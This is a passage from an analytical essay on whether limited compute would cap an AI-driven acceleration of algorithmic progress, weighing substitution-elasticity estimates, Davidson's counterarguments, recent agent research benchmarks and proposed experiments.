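| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero, but the results for ten times the labour barely differ between −0.2 and zero. Experience with modest changes in labour or compute is therefore little guide to the ceiling. For example, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that cutting compute fivefold, with the same human researchers, would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The formula gives a slowdown of 2.2 times if ρ is zero, 2.4 if it is −0.2 and 2.5 if it is −0.4. These figures are too close together for a guess of about two to show whether the ceiling is six (ρ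 = −0.4) or there is none (ρ = 0).

The ceiling of 32 also depends on giving research labour and experiments equal weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With a weight of two thirds on experiments and the same ρ of −0.2, the ceiling falls to 7.6. Davidson also treats research effort and the pace of software progress as the same thing, which is true in the research law only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 5.7.

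### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would accelerate without limit if compute stayed fixed and AI could replace human researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, r has to be above one. If σ is exactly one, the weight on labour reduces r, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. If the inputs are complements, fixed compute caps research effort, so β would have to be negative. With a negative β, even a constant human workforce could produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

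A ceiling can weaken the loop long before progress nears it. Davidson and Houlden assumed that 900 times as much labour would speed up software progress eightfold, and the formula with ρ = −0.2 gives a similar figure, about tenfold. But their simulation assumed that each further 1% of labour would raise research effort by 0.5%. With ρ = −0.2, that gain falls to 0.39% once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.2% once it has grown 900-fold. Reducing their central r of 1.2 in proportion to the fall from 0.5% to 0.2% gives 0.5. AI labour could then still make software progress much faster, but it would not bring the further acceleration that is supposed to follow.

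Setting ρ to zero removes the ceiling but does not guarantee an explosion. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, so they attribute only a third of the measured return to research to labour. They calculate that this puts all their estimates of r below one.

### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that wants to keep its costs down should respond by using more compute per researcher. How strongly it responds depends on how well compute can replace labour:

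ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.7, the company raises compute per researcher about fivefold, so compute takes up a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2.6, it raises compute per researcher about 400-fold, and compute takes up most of its budget.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 and, for shorter periods, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

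That result treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But researchers who work on larger models may need larger experiments. Suppose a laboratory's total research compute is ten times the size of a frontier training run, and a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of that run. The laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 experiments. If the frontier run triples in size and total research compute does not grow, the laboratory has enough for only 333.

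Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, which is proportional to E/T. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they could easily have replaced experiments with labour, they would have shifted their spending towards labour, so this version indicates that the two are strong complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

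In a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips, a developer may stop enlarging its training runs, and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run would then stop falling. The laboratory in the example would keep its 1,000 experiments, whereas companies in the data had to keep buying compute to maintain the same number. This removes one thing that slows research, but the laboratory would still have only 1,000 experiments for a rapidly growing number of AI researchers.

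The developer could go further and hold the capability of its largest model constant instead. If software efficiency then tripled, the frontier run would need a third of the compute, and the developer could run 3,000 experiments. For a while, though, its AI researchers would become more numerous and need less compute each, but they would not become more capable.

### How far to trust the estimates

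The study's weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 suggests a very different split, perhaps because much of what the company counted as training was experimental. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a similar split at MiniMax and Z.ai.

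The fixed ratio makes the second estimate especially hard to interpret. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate then depends on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices, after adjusting for the size of their training runs. They hardly did, which could mean that labour and experiments are complements, or only that companies choose their headcount for other reasons, such as building and selling products.

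The headcounts include all staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and a different calculation of compute prices.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
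| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row is an exception because its baseline σ is 0.89, which is below one. Taken literally, that estimate implies a ceiling of roughly 300 with equal weights, but its standard error is about 0.1, so it is also compatible with no ceiling.

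Whitfill and Wu note one reason to doubt the baseline. If compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed completely. But they do not claim to know which version is correct and ask readers to treat both with caution. A year later they co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

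### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Some critics of the software intelligence explosion take their value of ρ from the rest of the economy. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI argument based on a study of US manufacturing that found a σ of about 0.7. This implies a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. He has heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

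He thinks these figures are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers smarter and faster at thinking. Bottlenecks tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. These points weaken the evidence for a low ceiling, but they do not show that the ceiling for AI research is high.

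Davidson argues more directly that a low ceiling conflicts with what AI researchers believe about talent. In a survey he cites, eight researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, a company with such a staff would already reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing study, and no AI system could make its progress any faster. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. However, the survey is small, and nobody has seen a company staffed this way.

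He expects abundant labour to design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn from smaller ones. In the earlier example, researchers who could learn as much from 0.1% of a frontier run as from 1% could do 10,000 experiments instead of 1,000. But researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, because some algorithms work at large scales but not at small ones. For example, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, so small experiments can understate it.

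Software progress might also remove the ceiling by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of ρ, and an explosion requires only that r be above one. One objection is that this works only while experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. If useful experiments have to stay at 1% of the largest run's compute, better software makes each experiment more informative but doesn't increase the number of experiments. Training and inference efficiency may also improve at different rates, in which case the slower one becomes the bottleneck.

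Some historical evidence supports Davidson. If labour and compute were strong complements, a large change in their ratio should have made one of them a hard limit, yet companies have kept paying for both. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute per employee has grown about 1.6-fold a year, while other staff figures imply 2.5-fold. Even the slower rate would produce a thousandfold increase in about 15 years. In the version of the formula that uses raw compute, with ρ = −0.4, a company with a thousandth of today's compute per researcher would have gained only about 4% in research effort by doubling its research staff, so it would have had little reason to hire. With ρ = −0.2, it would have gained 14%.

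That argument works less well against the version with near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with total compute. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He argues that if these experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

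Growth in research labour may have hidden the effect of losing experiments. Suppose the number of near-frontier experiments fell by two thirds while research labour grew tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, research effort would still have risen by 7%, because the extra labour would have slightly more than offset the loss of experiments. But under the research law, effort must keep rising to hold percentage growth steady when ideas are getting harder to find. If software progress did stay steady, that is evidence for a ρ closer to zero or a growing ability to learn from small experiments. Individual companies may also have raised their budgets fast enough to keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before, even as the number the whole industry could afford fell.

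Finally, Davidson argues that progress needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck, such as better tools around a model or data that the model generates itself. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. He says that which of those two values is right makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because the formula already gives a threefold gap when labour has grown a thousandfold. He puts the probability of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Ho's figure of roughly 15% for a similar outcome is within that range, so they disagree more about how strong the bottleneck is than about the odds.

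### What AI researchers do with a fixed compute budget

Recent tests of AI agents give some idea of how far better judgement can replace experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts research problems with a budget of 40 hours on one H100. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. This design separates research judgement from programming skill.

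The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On these problems, better choices replaced more than half of the experiment compute. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute advantage in reaching expert-level scores has doubled about every three months. But their final scores on the full compute budget have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

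One part of the study comes close to varying labour while holding experiment compute fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised total cost by 53%, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have achieved nothing. On the study's approximate costs, the extra thinking cost over $100 a run, while 38% more time on the H100 would have cost about $38, so running the chip for longer is cheaper at this scale. At a frontier laboratory, where a single experiment can cost thousands of times as much, more thinking could easily be worth its price.

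AI systems could also reduce the number of experiments researchers need to run by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared them with a simple guess that each score would match the previous one. The best model closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the smallest error that random variation allows.

These results may not carry over to frontier research. The whole budget of 40 H100-hours is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and even 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4 is nearly 100,000 times as much. The problems also came with quick, reliable scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the compute advantage of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 official submissions by models contained a component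 new to the literature, so the gains came from using known methods well.

Agents also waste compute, which leaves room for a quick improvement. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated chip and found that only 52% of its time went to work needed for the answer. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the chip was idle for the rest. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem, but a program that managed their experiments removed over 80% of the extra time. Eliminating all the waste would give 1.9 times as much useful work from the same chips, but that gain can happen only once.

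Faster thinking alone would help even less. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day post-training project in which agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. Instant reasoning would barely have shortened the project. But the agents' inference made up only 9% of the $11,800 cost, so twice as much thinking would have added little to the total and could have been worthwhile if it had led to better experiments.

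Even with unlimited chips, researchers would still have to do some waiting, because they need the result of one experiment to design the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report on a related limit, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI researchers and combining their results. The production function has no such limit, so it may overstate what a sudden increase in labour could achieve.

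### Experiments that vary labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 studying the compute bottleneck by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also proposed testing whether algorithms found in small runs keep working in large ones, and measuring how much of software progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since run a small version of the data experiment. Randomly allocating compute remains harder to arrange. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomised both labour and experiment compute among the evidence they wanted, and warned that it would be expensive.

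They suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. It would cost even less to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The survey could show which input managers find scarcer, but it could not locate the ceiling, because no manager could answer precisely enough to distinguish between plausible values of ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 41% if ρ is zero, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4.

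A useful trial would need much larger differences, which are possible when the researchers are AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn's method could be extended by giving the same model a tenth of the usual compute, the usual amount or ten times as much, and testing the effect of ten times as much labour at each level. If ρ is zero, the extra labour should multiply research effort by 3.2 whatever the compute budget. If ρ is −0.2, it should multiply it by 2.2 on the smallest budget, 2.8 on the usual one and 3.6 on the largest. Whoever runs the trial would first have to decide what counts as ten times as much labour, since ten agents working in parallel may achieve less than one that thinks for ten times as long.

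Even a clear result on one chip would not show whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. To test that, a developer would have to limit some teams to small experiments, let others run experiments at 1% of frontier scale, and then try both groups' best ideas in a full-size run. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations have enough compute for such a test.
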